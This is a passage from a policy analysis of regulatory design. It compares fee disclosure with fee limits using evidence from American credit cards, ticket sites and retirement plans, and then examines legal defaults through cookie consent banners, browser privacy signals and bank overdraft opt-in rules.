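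Declarations can also become paper compliance, because law firms will quickly supply standard wording for them. The regulator should therefore ask for a figure that the hiring system already records, such as how often recruiters advanced a candidate against the software's recommendation. An employer whose recruiters almost never did so would need to explain why, although the reason might be that the recruiters and the software look for the same qualifications.

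The declarations and audits also need to be in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all. They had spent hundreds of hours looking for reports on scattered websites, and had seen new audits replace old ones at the same web address. A public register could still be incomplete. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use, but it relies on those agencies to report their tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). For hiring software, the regulator could compare the register with vendors' customer lists and write to the employers that appear only on the customer lists.

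## Choosing between disclosure and limits, as in fee rules

Once drafters know whom a rule covers, they must decide what it requires. A disclosure duty makes a firm tell people something, such as the size of a fee, but lets the firm keep charging it. A limit caps the fee or bans it in some circumstances. Disclosure is gentler because it takes no product off the market and leaves the decision to customers, but it lowers what people pay only if someone uses the information.

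Fee rules are useful for comparing disclosure with limits because their effects can be measured in money. One American law imposed both on the same credit cards in the same month.

### From a notice to a saving

For a disclosure to work, customers have to see it, understand it, compare it with other offers and then act on it. According to a commentary from PSCA, an American association of employers that run retirement plans, few savers read notices about pension fees, fewer understand them, and fewer still act on them.

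The losses multiply because each step applies only to the people who got through the one before. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay €100 a year more than a rival firm would charge, and a new rule requires their firm to send them a notice of the difference. The pass rates here are invented.

| Step | Share who pass | Customers left |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 50% | 500 |
| Understood | 50% | 250 |
| Compared with the rival's fee | 40% | 100 |
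| Acted on | 30% | 30 |

None of these rates is disastrous, but only 3% of customers switch. Those 30 people save a total of €3,000 a year, an average of €3 for each of the original 1,000. If a better design got every customer to see the notice, 60 would switch and the average would rise to €6.

Then the seller responds, and the response can matter more than all the earlier steps. If the firm cuts its fee by €20 to keep the remaining 970 customers, the total saving rises to €22,400. If it instead adds a €5 charge to their accounts, customers as a group end up €1,850 worse off than before the rule. A limit skips the first four steps because it lowers the fee even for customers who never hear of it, but sellers can respond to a limit too.

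### Fee limits and repayment notices on American credit cards

The CARD Act, an American credit card law of 2009, limited two fees. From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such charges in advance. From August 2010, it could generally charge no more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

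The disclosure duty also began in February 2010. Every monthly statement had to show how long the customer would take to clear the balance by making only minimum payments, and what that would cost. Beside this, the bank had to print the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, and the total cost of paying it off that way.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, measured both effects with monthly records of about 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the Act did not cover. The same bank divisions usually issued both kinds of card, and the holders' personal assets backed both. Subtracting the change in business cards from the change in consumer cards removes anything that affected both, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. The method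 assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before the Act.

| | Fee limits | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year | Share of accounts paying the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 points, from 5.3% |
| Saving per account | $22.58 a year | At most about 10 cents a year |
| Saving across all US cards | $11.9 billion a year | At most $57 million a year |

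The $57 million ceiling is based on the generous assumption that everyone who moved to the 36-month amount had previously paid nothing. The fee limits still saved more than 200 times as much.

Borrowers with poor credit records gained the most. Before the Act, those with the lowest credit scores paid 23.3% of their balance a year in fees and 20.6% in interest. Among all borrowers with scores below 660, fees fell by 5.3 percentage points, or about $58 per account. Most of that drop came from over-limit fees, which fell almost to zero. Banks still approved many of the purchases that took customers over their limit, but stopped charging a fee for them.

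The banking industry had warned that lenders would recover the money by charging higher interest or lending less. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence of either, but their estimate is imprecise enough that banks could have recovered up to 61% of the lost fees. Even then, customers would have saved roughly $4.6 billion a year.

Economic theory suggests why the recovery was small. If customers considered every charge when they chose a card, a bank that lost one fee could raise another by the same amount without losing business. A bank facing strong competition would also have no spare profit, so it would have to replace the lost income. A limit therefore saves customers most where competition is weak and people overlook the limited fee.

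The comparison is a little unfair to disclosure. Many banks put the notice only in the monthly statement, which people who bank online rarely open, so a large share of customers probably never saw it. The over-limit rule changed the default rather than setting a limit, since banks could still charge anyone who agreed. The late-fee cap did set a limit, but its effect faded somewhat. By November 2010 banks were charging $35 more often than $25, because more customers had a recent late payment, which permitted the higher fee. The data end in December 2011, so banks may have introduced new kinds of fee after that.

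Sellers have undone more of the benefit of other limits. When American law capped the fees banks collect from shops on debit card payments, banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue elsewhere, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) analyses a rule that restricts price rises at petrol stations. A station that lowers its price when demand is weak may be unable to raise it later, so it has a reason to keep the price high. In the paper's model, the rule never lowers the average price and sometimes raises it.

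### Showing the fee first or last

The credit card notice reached people after they had borrowed the money. An experiment at StubHub, an American ticket resale site, showed that a disclosure can have much more effect when people see it while they are choosing.

StubHub had included its fees, about 15% of the ticket price, in the prices it showed from the first page. In late August 2015 it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to a version that added the fees only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for several million users. Visitors who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought chose tickets about 5% more expensive on average.

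In the website's records, visitors who had not yet seen the fees were 19% more likely to click on a ticket. Once the full price appeared at checkout, they were 45% less likely to complete a purchase than visitors who saw the fees from the start, but enough of them carried on to more than make up for that. Experience helped only a little, since even visitors who had been to the site at least ten times spent 15% more when the fees came last.

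An earlier StubHub experiment, in 2012, varied the display by football match instead of by visitor and gave similar results. But showing fees late does not always raise sales. A study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema found that hiding a surcharge for 3D films until checkout led more people to start a purchase and more to abandon it, and the two effects cancelled out.

Both versions of the StubHub site showed the same fee before anyone paid, so both would have complied with a rule that required only disclosure before payment. Yet one brought in a fifth more revenue. After the experiment, StubHub moved the whole site to late fees, which competitors such as Ticketmaster already used. A company that shows its full price up front while its rivals do not gives up sales, which is a good argument for binding a whole industry at once.

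Putting the fee on the first page may not be enough either, if it is listed as a separate item. *Price Transparency* (Hossain, 2026) describes an experiment by Althenyan and Morwitz in which people shortlisted three of six hotels and then picked one. About half chose the best hotel when they saw a single total price, compared with about 25% when the surcharge was listed beside the base price and about 20% when it was shown later. Participants in this online survey gained nothing by choosing well, so they may have skipped arithmetic that they would have done with their own money.

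### The American rule on ticket and hotel fees

In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters about hidden fees to 22 hotel operators, according to *Price Transparency* (Ovadia, 2026). In 2024, it issued a rule on fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging, which took effect on 12 May 2025. The rule does not prohibit any type or amount of fee, according to Skift's *FTC Issues Final Rule on Junk Fees* (2024). A hotel may still charge for its pool, but if guests cannot decline the charge, the hotel must include it in the price it advertises.

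The total must also be more prominent than any other price on the page, except the final amount due at payment. Travel Market Report notes that sellers can leave government charges, shipping and optional extras out of the total. An evaluator should first check whether sellers have moved other charges into these categories, for example when a venue starts describing a compulsory fee as optional.

Firms cannot easily satisfy this rule only on paper, because the rule is meant to change the price display itself, which anyone with a web browser can check. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, and the FTC publicly warned StubHub within days of the rule taking effect, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The benefits are less certain, because the FTC's estimate that consumers would spend 53 million fewer hours a year searching for true prices was a forecast (Fortune, 2024).

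Britain has gone further by requiring a total that includes taxes and delivery costs. It also treats fees added late in a purchase as automatically unfair, so the regulator does not have to prove that a fee misled anyone. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau reports that the regulator announced its first fine under these powers in April 2026, against two driving schools with the same owner.

Business groups object that some prices cannot be known in advance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Why Mandatory Upfront Pricing Regulation May Backfire* (2026) cites firms whose final price depends on what the customer selects, and warns that more information is not always better. The British rules partly meet this objection, since a seller that cannot calculate a charge beforehand must explain the calculation method as prominently as it shows the total.

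Whether a disclosure is adequate also depends on who is reading it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online shops serve AI shopping agents, notes that a page can comply with the American rule by stating that tax will be added at checkout. A person can estimate the tax and continue, but an agent told to stop unless it can confirm that the total is within a fixed budget may have to give up.

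### How sellers respond to a published price

Making prices easier for customers to compare also makes them easier for sellers to compare. In 2019, after pressure from European regulators, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices it showed to visitors from the European Union. Tran, Madio and colleagues, in *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, found that hosts cut their cleaning fees by 2–4%, but hosts who had never charged a cleaning fee raised their nightly price by 5–6%.

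Suppose a host charges €100 a night with no cleaning fee, and a neighbour advertises €90 and adds €20 for cleaning. While Airbnb hid the fee, the first host looked more expensive. Once the site displayed €110 for the neighbour, the first host could see that they could charge more. *Cleanin’ It Up*, a later version of the paper by Tran, Madio and colleagues, attributes the price increases to hosts who had been watching only their competitors' visible base prices. Guests could now compare listings accurately, but many of them paid more. Whether the policy succeeded depends on whether it was meant to make comparison easier or to lower what guests paid.

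Sellers can also adapt their prices to the disclosed measure. In Mexico's privatised pension system, the companies that managed people's savings charged one fee on new contributions and another on the existing balance, which made their fees hard to compare. The government combined the two into a single published index. *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms* (Duarte and Hastings, 2012) found that savers responded to the index and that the companies rearranged their fees to score well on it.

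For example, suppose the index is the yearly cost for a standard saver who contributes 1,000 pesos and has a balance of 10,000. A company cuts its fee on contributions from 10% to 2% and raises its fee on balances from 0.5% to 1%.

| Saver | Contribution | Balance | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard saver in the index | 1,000 | 10,000 | 150 | 120 |
| Older saver | 1,000 | 40,000 | 300 | 420 |

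The company's score improves by 20%. If it has equal numbers of both kinds of saver, it also collects 20% more in fees. Nobody has broken a rule or published a false figure, and savers who trust the index will move their money to this company. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing costs for several kinds of saver, or by requiring companies to calculate each person's cost from that person's own account, so that companies could no longer design fees around a standard saver.

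### A disclosure that lowered fees

The strongest evidence for disclosure comes from American 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that employers set up for their staff. The employer chooses which investment funds to offer, usually with help from a company that keeps the records and gives advice. That company may earn some of its income indirectly, from a share of the fees that funds charge savers, which gives it a reason to recommend expensive funds.

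From 2009 the US Department of Labor required employers with more than 100 people in their plan to report these payments to it. Surveys still found that many employers did not know whether their provider received any. One possible reason is that they let the provider fill in the form, and so complied without learning what was in it.

In 2012 the department added two rules. The first required providers to give employers an estimate of everything the providers expected to earn from the plan, or risk substantial penalties. Employers then had to consider whether the amount was reasonable. The second required employers to give their staff a clear comparison of each fund's costs and returns.

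*I Can See Clearly Now* (Badoer, Costello and James, 2018) followed 39,519 plans from 2010 to 2014. Indirect payments, as a share of plan assets, fell by 36% relative to their average. In larger plans, direct fees largely replaced them, and total fees did not clearly fall. Total fees did fall in smaller plans, whose employers had probably known less about what they were paying. In a random sample of 400 plans, the small ones also began adding funds that collected lower fees to pass on to advisers.

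Fees might have been falling anyway, and five years of data are not enough to tell. Badoer and colleagues therefore compared retirement plan funds with funds for ordinary investors, which the new rules did not affect. After 2012, fund companies introduced many more low-fee versions of their funds for retirement plans, but there was no such increase for ordinary investors.

The notices to staff seem to have had some effect too. According to a summary from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, a study by Kronlund, Pool and colleagues found that many savers moved to cheaper funds. The information in the notices had long been public, but savers had to look for it in fund prospectuses and regulatory filings. The PSCA commentary, written seven years after the rules began, expresses doubt and asks for proof that savers had benefited.

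These rules differ from the credit card notice in several ways. An employer that replaces an expensive fund lowers costs for everyone who holds it, including staff who never read their notice. The employer also had a legal duty to assess the figures, and the provider risked a penalty. Savers who did read their notice could move to another fund in the same plan, whereas the credit card notice contained only advice to repay faster, which some borrowers could not afford to do.

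### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, both law professors, made the best-known case against disclosure rules in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people face far too many disclosures to read, about decisions they often do not want to make and lack the background to understand. Each notice may be sensible by itself, but its drafter rarely considers the others. Cookie consent banners add to the total, since a person browsing the web may see several in an hour.

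In their view, simpler notices will not solve the problem, because a shorter notice does not make a complicated loan simpler. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it appears to cost little and offends few people. When it fails, they tend to require more of it, and may put off measures that would work better.

Disclosure can help customers who never read it. If enough customers compare prices, sellers have to offer everybody a better deal, and journalists, price comparison sites and employers can do the reading for the rest. But some sellers can tell their customers apart and offer the better deal only to some of them. The 401(k) providers appear to have charged less knowledgeable employers more while giving larger ones a better price, so the vigilance of some employers did not protect the others.

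Restaurant hygiene grades are often cited as a case where disclosure worked. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to post a letter grade from their latest inspection near the entrance. Customers could read the grade at a glance while choosing where to eat, and compare it with the one next door. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved, that restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

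The health result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with more data and found no clear effect of the grades on illness. They traced the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had distorted the comparison. The grades are still good evidence that disclosure can change what businesses do, at least when an inspector is watching, but weak evidence that it made diners safer.

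Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about most notices that ask ordinary people to study an unfamiliar subject, and the credit card results are what they would have predicted. Their argument is weaker for a single figure shown when people are making a choice, as the StubHub experiment shows, and for disclosure to a reader whose job is to act on it.

### Choosing the duty

A limit is better than disclosure when regulators can identify a practice that few customers would knowingly accept. When American banks had to get customers' permission to charge over-limit fees, the fees almost disappeared, which suggests that few customers valued them. A limit is a poor choice when regulators cannot tell what the right level is, or when customers reasonably want different things, as buyers of tickets and hotel rooms do.

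When disclosure is the better choice, the rule should name a reader who can act on the information and require that reader to use it. The rule should also specify when and where the disclosed figure appears. Regulators should expect firms to design their prices around whatever the figure measures, and should keep the power to revise the formula without a new law.

Reporting to a regulator can be useful even if no customer sees the reports. The 2009 filings did little to inform employers, but they later allowed researchers to measure what the 2012 rules achieved. The credit card study also depended on data that a banking regulator had been collecting since 2008. A drafter who does not yet know enough to set a limit can require reports first and include a date for deciding whether to impose a limit.

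Regulators can also test a notice before requiring it. A large website can show two versions to randomly chosen visitors and compare what they buy, as StubHub did in less than two weeks. A rule could require the biggest firms to run such a test on the proposed wording and give the regulator the results, including any that show the notice made no difference.

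## Setting the default, as in cookie consent

When disclosure seems too weak and a limit too blunt, a drafter can change the default, which is what happens when nobody makes a choice. The credit card rule on over-limit fees did this, as does automatic enrolment in workplace pensions, the usual success story for defaults. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began putting new employees into its savings plan unless they asked to stay out. Participation was 86%, against 49% among similar employees who had to sign up.

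European cookie law also sets a default. A visitor who does nothing has not consented, so the website may not track them. In practice, a banner often covers part of the page until the visitor clicks something. The easiest button then becomes the real default, and the website, which usually earns money from tracking, chooses the buttons.

### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

The European Union first regulated cookies in its ePrivacy Directive of 2002. According to *Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025), a Dutch member of the European Parliament had proposed prohibiting cookies without the user's prior explicit consent. Advertisers lobbied to "save the cookies", and lawmakers settled on a weaker rule that kept tracking as the default but required websites to inform visitors and let them refuse.

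An amendment in 2009 reversed this, at least on paper. A website could now store or read information on a visitor's device only if the visitor had consented, unless the service could not work without doing so. An official statement issued with the amendment said that the existing right to refuse had not changed. But in joint opinions in 2010 and 2011, the national data protection regulators concluded that websites needed consent before setting a cookie.

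National laws then diverged, and the advertising industry adopted an interpretation it hoped would satisfy all of them. Websites would show a prominent notice and treat anyone who stayed on the page as having consented. Edelman described the same process in American employment law, where employers defined a duty that legislators had left vague.

The General Data Protection Regulation, enforceable from 2018, ruled out that reading. Consent now requires a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Klonick treats this as the point when an active choice became compulsory. Nouwens and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the older definition just as strictly, so websites that relied on a visitor's silence had probably been breaking the law all along.

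Neither law requires a banner. A website can comply by tracking nobody, or by leaving tracking off and putting a link in the footer for people who want personalised advertising. A company that earns money from tracking has little reason to do either, because few visitors would go looking for the link. It can ask everyone on arrival instead, and the laws leave it a good deal of freedom in how it asks.

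### The effect of one extra click

The largest study of how people answer cookie banners, *I Refuse if You Let Me* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023), comes from a company that supplies them. It covers more than 4 million choices that visitors to 434 websites made between July and early October 2022. Until 24 August, the company's banner had one button for accepting all cookies and another for "custom permissions". To refuse, visitors had to open a second window and switch off each category of cookie. Between 1% and 4% of visitors did so, depending on the region.

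On 25 August the company added a "Reject All" button for visitors from countries covered by the European regulation. The share of visitors refusing cookies rose to about 21%.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised experiment, and only 71,640 of the choices came from those countries. Most of the rest came from Latin America, where the banner did not change and refusals stayed at about 2%, so a worldwide change in attitudes is an unlikely explanation. However, new websites joined during the study, which may have changed the mix of visitors. The logs also leave out people who ignored the banner, which matters a great deal because the law counts silence as refusal.

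Banner design also affected consent in controlled experiments. At the request of the French data protection regulator, Bielova and colleagues (2024) randomly showed different cookie banners to 3,947 people in France. Acceptance rose from 83% to 96% when the first screen had no reject button, according to Nouwens and colleagues' review of the research. The designs also influenced what participants chose when they later saw a neutral banner. Two smaller experiments in the review found larger increases in acceptance, from 55% to 77% and from about 60% to 90%.

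Smaller design details have less predictable effects. In one experiment, changing the reject option from a text link to a button made people five to twelve times more likely to use it. Highlighting the accept button had a clear effect in some studies and none in others. People were more willing to click "only necessary cookies" than "reject", possibly because they feared a plain refusal would break the website.

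Acceptance rates do not reliably show visitors' real preferences, even when a banner makes refusing easy. With such banners, acceptance ranged from 55% to 83% across these experiments, and many people probably have no settled view and want to read the page. A drafter can still use the results, because a visitor who refuses when refusing takes one click but accepts when it takes four has not expressed a wish for tracking.

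### A scan of 254,148 websites

In a scan by Nouwens and colleagues, only 15% of cookie banners met minimal legal conditions, mainly because most did not offer a one-click refusal. For each of 31 countries, the researchers took the most popular websites under the national domain, such as .fr or .pl, up to a limit of 10,000. Their software visited the sites from Denmark between 12 August and 4 September 2024, collected data from 254,148 of them and found 169,901 banners.

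A banner was minimally compliant if it met three conditions:

- The first screen had both an accept and a reject option, of similar visual prominence.
- No optional category of tracking was switched on in advance.
- The visitor could choose between purposes, either on the first screen or through a settings button.

About 88% of the banners had an accept option, but only 45% had a reject option. Visitors could not choose between purposes in 30% of the banners, the reject option was harder to see than the accept option in 24%, and an option was switched on in advance in 3%. Spain had the highest share of compliant banners, at 28%, and Slovenia had the lowest, at 3%.

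These percentages exclude the third of websites that had no banner. Some of those may not track anybody, which would make them the most compliant sites in the sample. For the sites with banners, 15% is roughly the upper limit on compliance, because the software did not check whether tracking began before the visitor answered, or whether visitors could later change their minds.

The result also depends on how strictly the researchers read the law. Regulators agree that refusing must be as easy as accepting, but they do not all agree on colours or on what closing a banner means. Even if the researchers had tested only for a reject option, the most basic requirement, just 45% of the banners would have passed, six years after the large fines became possible.

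### The companies that supply the banners

At least 67% of the banners came from consent management platforms, which are companies that supply ready-made banners. The researchers identified 115 of these companies, and the three largest supplied more than a third of the ready-made banners. The share of banners that passed the test varied greatly between suppliers.

| Supplier | Banners found | Minimally compliant |
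|---|---|---|
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |

The identity of the supplier explained 17.8% of the variance in compliance between websites, compared with 0.8% for the existence of official guidance and 0.1% for the website's popularity. The 17.8% may be somewhat inflated. Judging by the published statistics, the calculation covered all 270,369 addresses that the team tried to visit, including sites with no banner, so part of the figure may reflect the difference between having a supplier's banner and having none.

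The gaps in the table do not have that problem, but they partly reflect website owners' choices, not just the suppliers' influence. Owners can usually adjust the banner they buy, and an owner who wants as many acceptances as possible may pick a supplier that makes this easy. Shopify, which builds the banner into its online shops, probably leaves its customers fewer decisions to get wrong.

Suppliers are still an attractive target for a regulator because there are so few of them. If the three largest had supplied only compliant banners, about 34,500 more websites would have passed, raising the overall compliance rate from 15% to about 35%. No authority could inspect that many websites one at a time. However, the legal duty falls mainly on the website. A supplier that insisted on fair banners could lose customers to one that did not, so a rule aimed at suppliers would have to bind all of them.

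Countries where regulators had fined companies over cookies were not detectably more compliant than the others, once the researchers allowed for suppliers, guidance and popularity. Guidance was associated with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in compliance. Nouwens and colleagues warn against concluding that fines do not work, because nobody keeps a complete list of them, regulators do not always publish them, and their effect may depend on their size, timing and press coverage. Regulators may also fine companies most often where compliance is worst, which would hide a real benefit. Britain's regulator reports progress from its campaign on the 1,000 most popular websites.

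### What happens after a refusal

A fair cookie banner does not protect users if the website ignores their choice. Two studies published in 2025 used software to click the banner buttons and record what the browser then sent, to test whether websites followed the choice.

In *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) studied popular English-language websites with banners from two leading suppliers, OneTrust and Cookiebot. In October 2024, they visited the same sites through connections in eight places, ten times each. Their software rejected every cookie category it could, reloaded the page, opened other pages on the site and recorded which cookies the browser sent. When visited from Ireland, 86% of the sites used at least one cookie that the software had rejected. On 90%, the software found at least one cookie that the banner had never listed, so visitors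 could not have rejected it.

These tests are strict, since a site failed if it let a single cookie through in any of ten visits. When the researchers repeated a sample of the checks by hand, they confirmed about nine in ten. They caution that some of what they call violations may be legal, because consent is not the only legal ground for using personal data. That defence is weaker for advertising cookies in Europe, where the ePrivacy Directive requires consent for the cookie itself.

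Much of the failure looks like poor workmanship. The supplier's software can block a tracker only if the website's developer has labelled the tracker's code correctly and placed the supplier's code ahead of it. Suppliers scan websites for cookies to list, but the scans can miss cookies that load with an embedded video. Nobody complains, because the cookies are invisible to visitors. The website's owner has a banner that looks compliant and may sincerely believe it works, which makes this an example of unplanned decoupling.

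European law still appears to have restrained tracking, even though it has not made refusals reliable. The same sites loaded about 9 cookies from other companies when Tang and colleagues visited from Ireland, and about 29 when they visited from Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law. The gap may arise because advertisers value American visitors more, but visits from Britain gave almost the same figure as visits from Ireland, and every place they tested outside Europe gave at least twice as many.

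The other study concerns people who accept cookies on some websites and refuse them on others. Suppose somebody accepts cookies on a news site, and an advertising company stores an identification number in their browser. They then open a shopping site that loads an image from the same company. The browser sends the number with the request for the image, before they have answered the shopping site's cookie banner.

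In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues had software accept the cookie banners on half of a list of 20,000 websites and then visit the other half. About 50% of the second group sent at least one of the resulting cookies to a tracking company before the software had made any choice. Clicking "reject" made no immediate difference, and reloading the page afterwards stopped only a quarter of the cookies. Of the roughly 5,900 websites where the software had accepted, 90 that demanded either consent or payment set more than 35% of the cookies.

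European law treats each website's request for consent separately, but the advertising companies behind the websites recognize the same browser across them. Consent given on one website can therefore become the default on others.

### Defaults in the browser and the phone

A browser or phone can apply one privacy choice to every website or app. The first serious attempt at this was Do Not Track, a signal that browsers could send with every request from about 2010. No law required websites to obey it. In 2012 Microsoft announced that a new version of Internet Explorer would send it by default, and advertising groups objected that a setting nobody had chosen did not express a preference. Most websites ignored the signal, and the group drafting a standard for it closed in 2019.

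Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, works in much the same way, but some US states require businesses to honour it. In California, a business that sells or shares personal information must treat the signal as a valid request to opt out. The state's attorney general enforced this rule in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal. Colorado has required businesses to honour it since July 2024 and Connecticut since January 2025, and several other states have similar rules.

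These laws leave tracking on by default and make it easier to switch off. Users still have to find the setting or install a browser that has it, such as Firefox or Brave. A California law passed in 2025 requires every browser to offer the setting from January 2027, but not to turn it on by default.

The signal's technical effect is also partial. In the test by Rasaii and colleagues, sending it cut the number of carried-over cookies by 30% on average, and rejecting the banner as well removed another 32% on later visits. The browser only passes on a request, and the website's operator decides how to respond.

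Apple went further in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to show a standard prompt before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has two choices, to allow tracking or to ask the app not to track. If the user refuses, the phone withholds the advertising identifier that companies had used to recognise the device. Industry estimates of how many people allow tracking range from about a quarter to nearly half, all well below the acceptance rates of most cookie banners. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

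App makers found ways to recover some of the loss. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. Apps could no longer get the identifier without permission, but they contained about as many tracking tools as before. Some combined other details about the phone into a substitute identifier, which Apple's rules forbid.

The prompt also let Apple set rules for a business in which it competes. Advertisers and publishers complained to competition authorities, and in March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted that Apple could ask users for permission but objected to how Apple did so. The prompt did not satisfy European privacy law by itself, so other companies had to show a consent banner as well. Users could refuse once but had to agree twice, and Apple had treated its own apps more leniently. The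 Italian authority fined Apple about €98 million in December 2025. Apple says that the prompt protects privacy and that its own services don't track people across other companies' products.

Both claims can be true, because a company can profit from setting a default that people like. The company that controls a phone or browser can enforce a refusal in a way that a website's banner can't, so a rule that relies on this power should also require the company to treat its own products the same way.

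### The rise and fall of Article 88b

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to honour machine-readable choices sent by the visitor's browser, with an exemption for media companies. The requirement was in Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws at once. Member states' negotiators removed the article on 18 June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

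Supporters say the proposal for browser signals would have let people answer once. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, describes it as the only part of the package meant to make life easier for users as well as companies, and names Germany and Google among its opponents. In their *Open Letter*, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb and 18 other groups, businesses and academics urge the EU to "kill the cookie banner". They want signals to be binding for each company and each purpose, so that a person could refuse advertising cookies in general and still allow them on a newspaper's site. This would address the complaint that a single browser setting is too crude.

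Publishers object that browser makers would control the consent question. European newspapers argued this in an open letter in 2017, after the Commission first proposed moving cookie choices into browser settings. Google makes the most popular browser, sells advertising, and already knows a great deal about people signed in to its services. A small publisher lacks that information and depends more on cookies. If the browser presents refusal as the natural choice, the publisher loses revenue and never gets the chance to explain why it needs the money. Another objection is legal. Consent must be specific and informed, and a person setting up a browser knows nothing yet about the websites they will visit.

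The legal objection is convincing against a general "accept" signal but much weaker against a general "refuse" signal, since nobody needs to be well informed to say no. The worry about browser makers is serious, as the French case against Apple suggests. But keeping the banner lets websites and their suppliers design the question, and they aren't neutral either, because most of the suppliers' customers want visitors to accept.

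Klonick would abolish the banner without waiting for an agreed replacement. She argues that banners teach people to click without thinking and let politicians claim to have dealt with privacy, while trackers switch to methods that do not need cookies. That may be right about banners, but repealing the consent rule first would make tracking the default again until lawmakers agreed on something better. The 2017 proposal spent eight years in negotiation before the Commission gave up on it.

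Member states agreed their full negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position leaves out Article 88b and keeps the consent rule in the ePrivacy Directive. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the two main changes for websites. They would no longer need consent for six purposes, including counting visitors and measuring advertisements matched only to the page, and they would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

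The exemptions let a website do without a banner if it gives up tracking individuals. That lowers the cost of real change, which is C in the inequality for a firm's choice. The four-month waiting period protects people who refuse less than it sounds. If one in ten of the people still refusing gives in or clicks the wrong button each time a website asks again, three repeat requests in a year would turn 27% of refusals into acceptances. With the six-month wait in an earlier draft, the figure would be 19%. People who accept are not reminded that they could refuse.

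None of this is law yet. Talks on the final text can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which it still lacked in late October. noyb's *Ranking* reports that members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the camps as still far apart. Parliament could restore Article 88b, but it would then have to persuade the governments that removed it to accept it.

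### How American banks undid a default

The law on cookie banners requires websites to ask a question, which invites them to manipulate the answer. American overdraft fees suggest that this problem is more general. Until 2010 many banks automatically let customers overspend with a debit card and charged them about $35 each time. That summer a Federal Reserve rule changed the default, so that a bank could charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments only if the customer had opted in. If the customer did nothing, the bank would decline the payment without charging a fee.

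*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks worked against each of the forces that normally keep people at a default. Changing a default usually takes effort, so banks let customers opt in by pressing a button at a cash machine or answering a question on the telephone. People dislike losing what they have, so marketing presented the service as protection that customers were about to lose. Where people read the default as advice, bank staff were available to advise the opposite.

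Customers' confusion also helped the banks. In a 2011 survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, an American consumer group, 60% of those who had opted in said an important reason was to avoid a fee for a declined card, although banks did not generally charge one. Another common reason was to stop cheques from bouncing, but the rule did not cover cheques.

The default looks like a worse failure when measured by fees than by customers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in 2013 that the share of new customers opting in ranged from under 10% at some banks to more than 40% at others, so the default held for most people. But the customers who had overdrawn most often before the rule were also the most likely to opt in. In a 2014 study, the CFPB found that 8% of accounts paid nearly 75% of all overdraft fees. If half of those customers opt in and nobody else does, the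 bank keeps more than a third of its fees with only 4% of its customers.

Some banks got a much larger share of customers to opt in to overdraft service. In 2017 the CFPB sued TCF National Bank, where about 66% of customers had opted in, and alleged that the bank had placed the question among items people had to initial to open an account. The bank agreed in 2018 to return $25 million to customers.

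The law made the same change to over-limit fees on credit cards in the same year, and those fees almost disappeared, probably because banks had less to gain from defending them. The credit card rules also restricted the size of the fee, and a bank that approved a purchase over the limit could still earn interest on the debt. Customers repay most debit card overdrafts within days, so the fee is nearly all the bank can earn from them.

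### When a default will hold

Willis concludes that a default set by law tends to fail when firms have a strong motive to oppose it and can reach the customer, and when customers find the decision confusing and are unsure what they want. Automatic pension enrolment lacks the first condition because employers seldom profit from keeping staff out of the plan. Cookie consent meets all four conditions. A website can reach every visitor at the moment of choice, and it can ask again.

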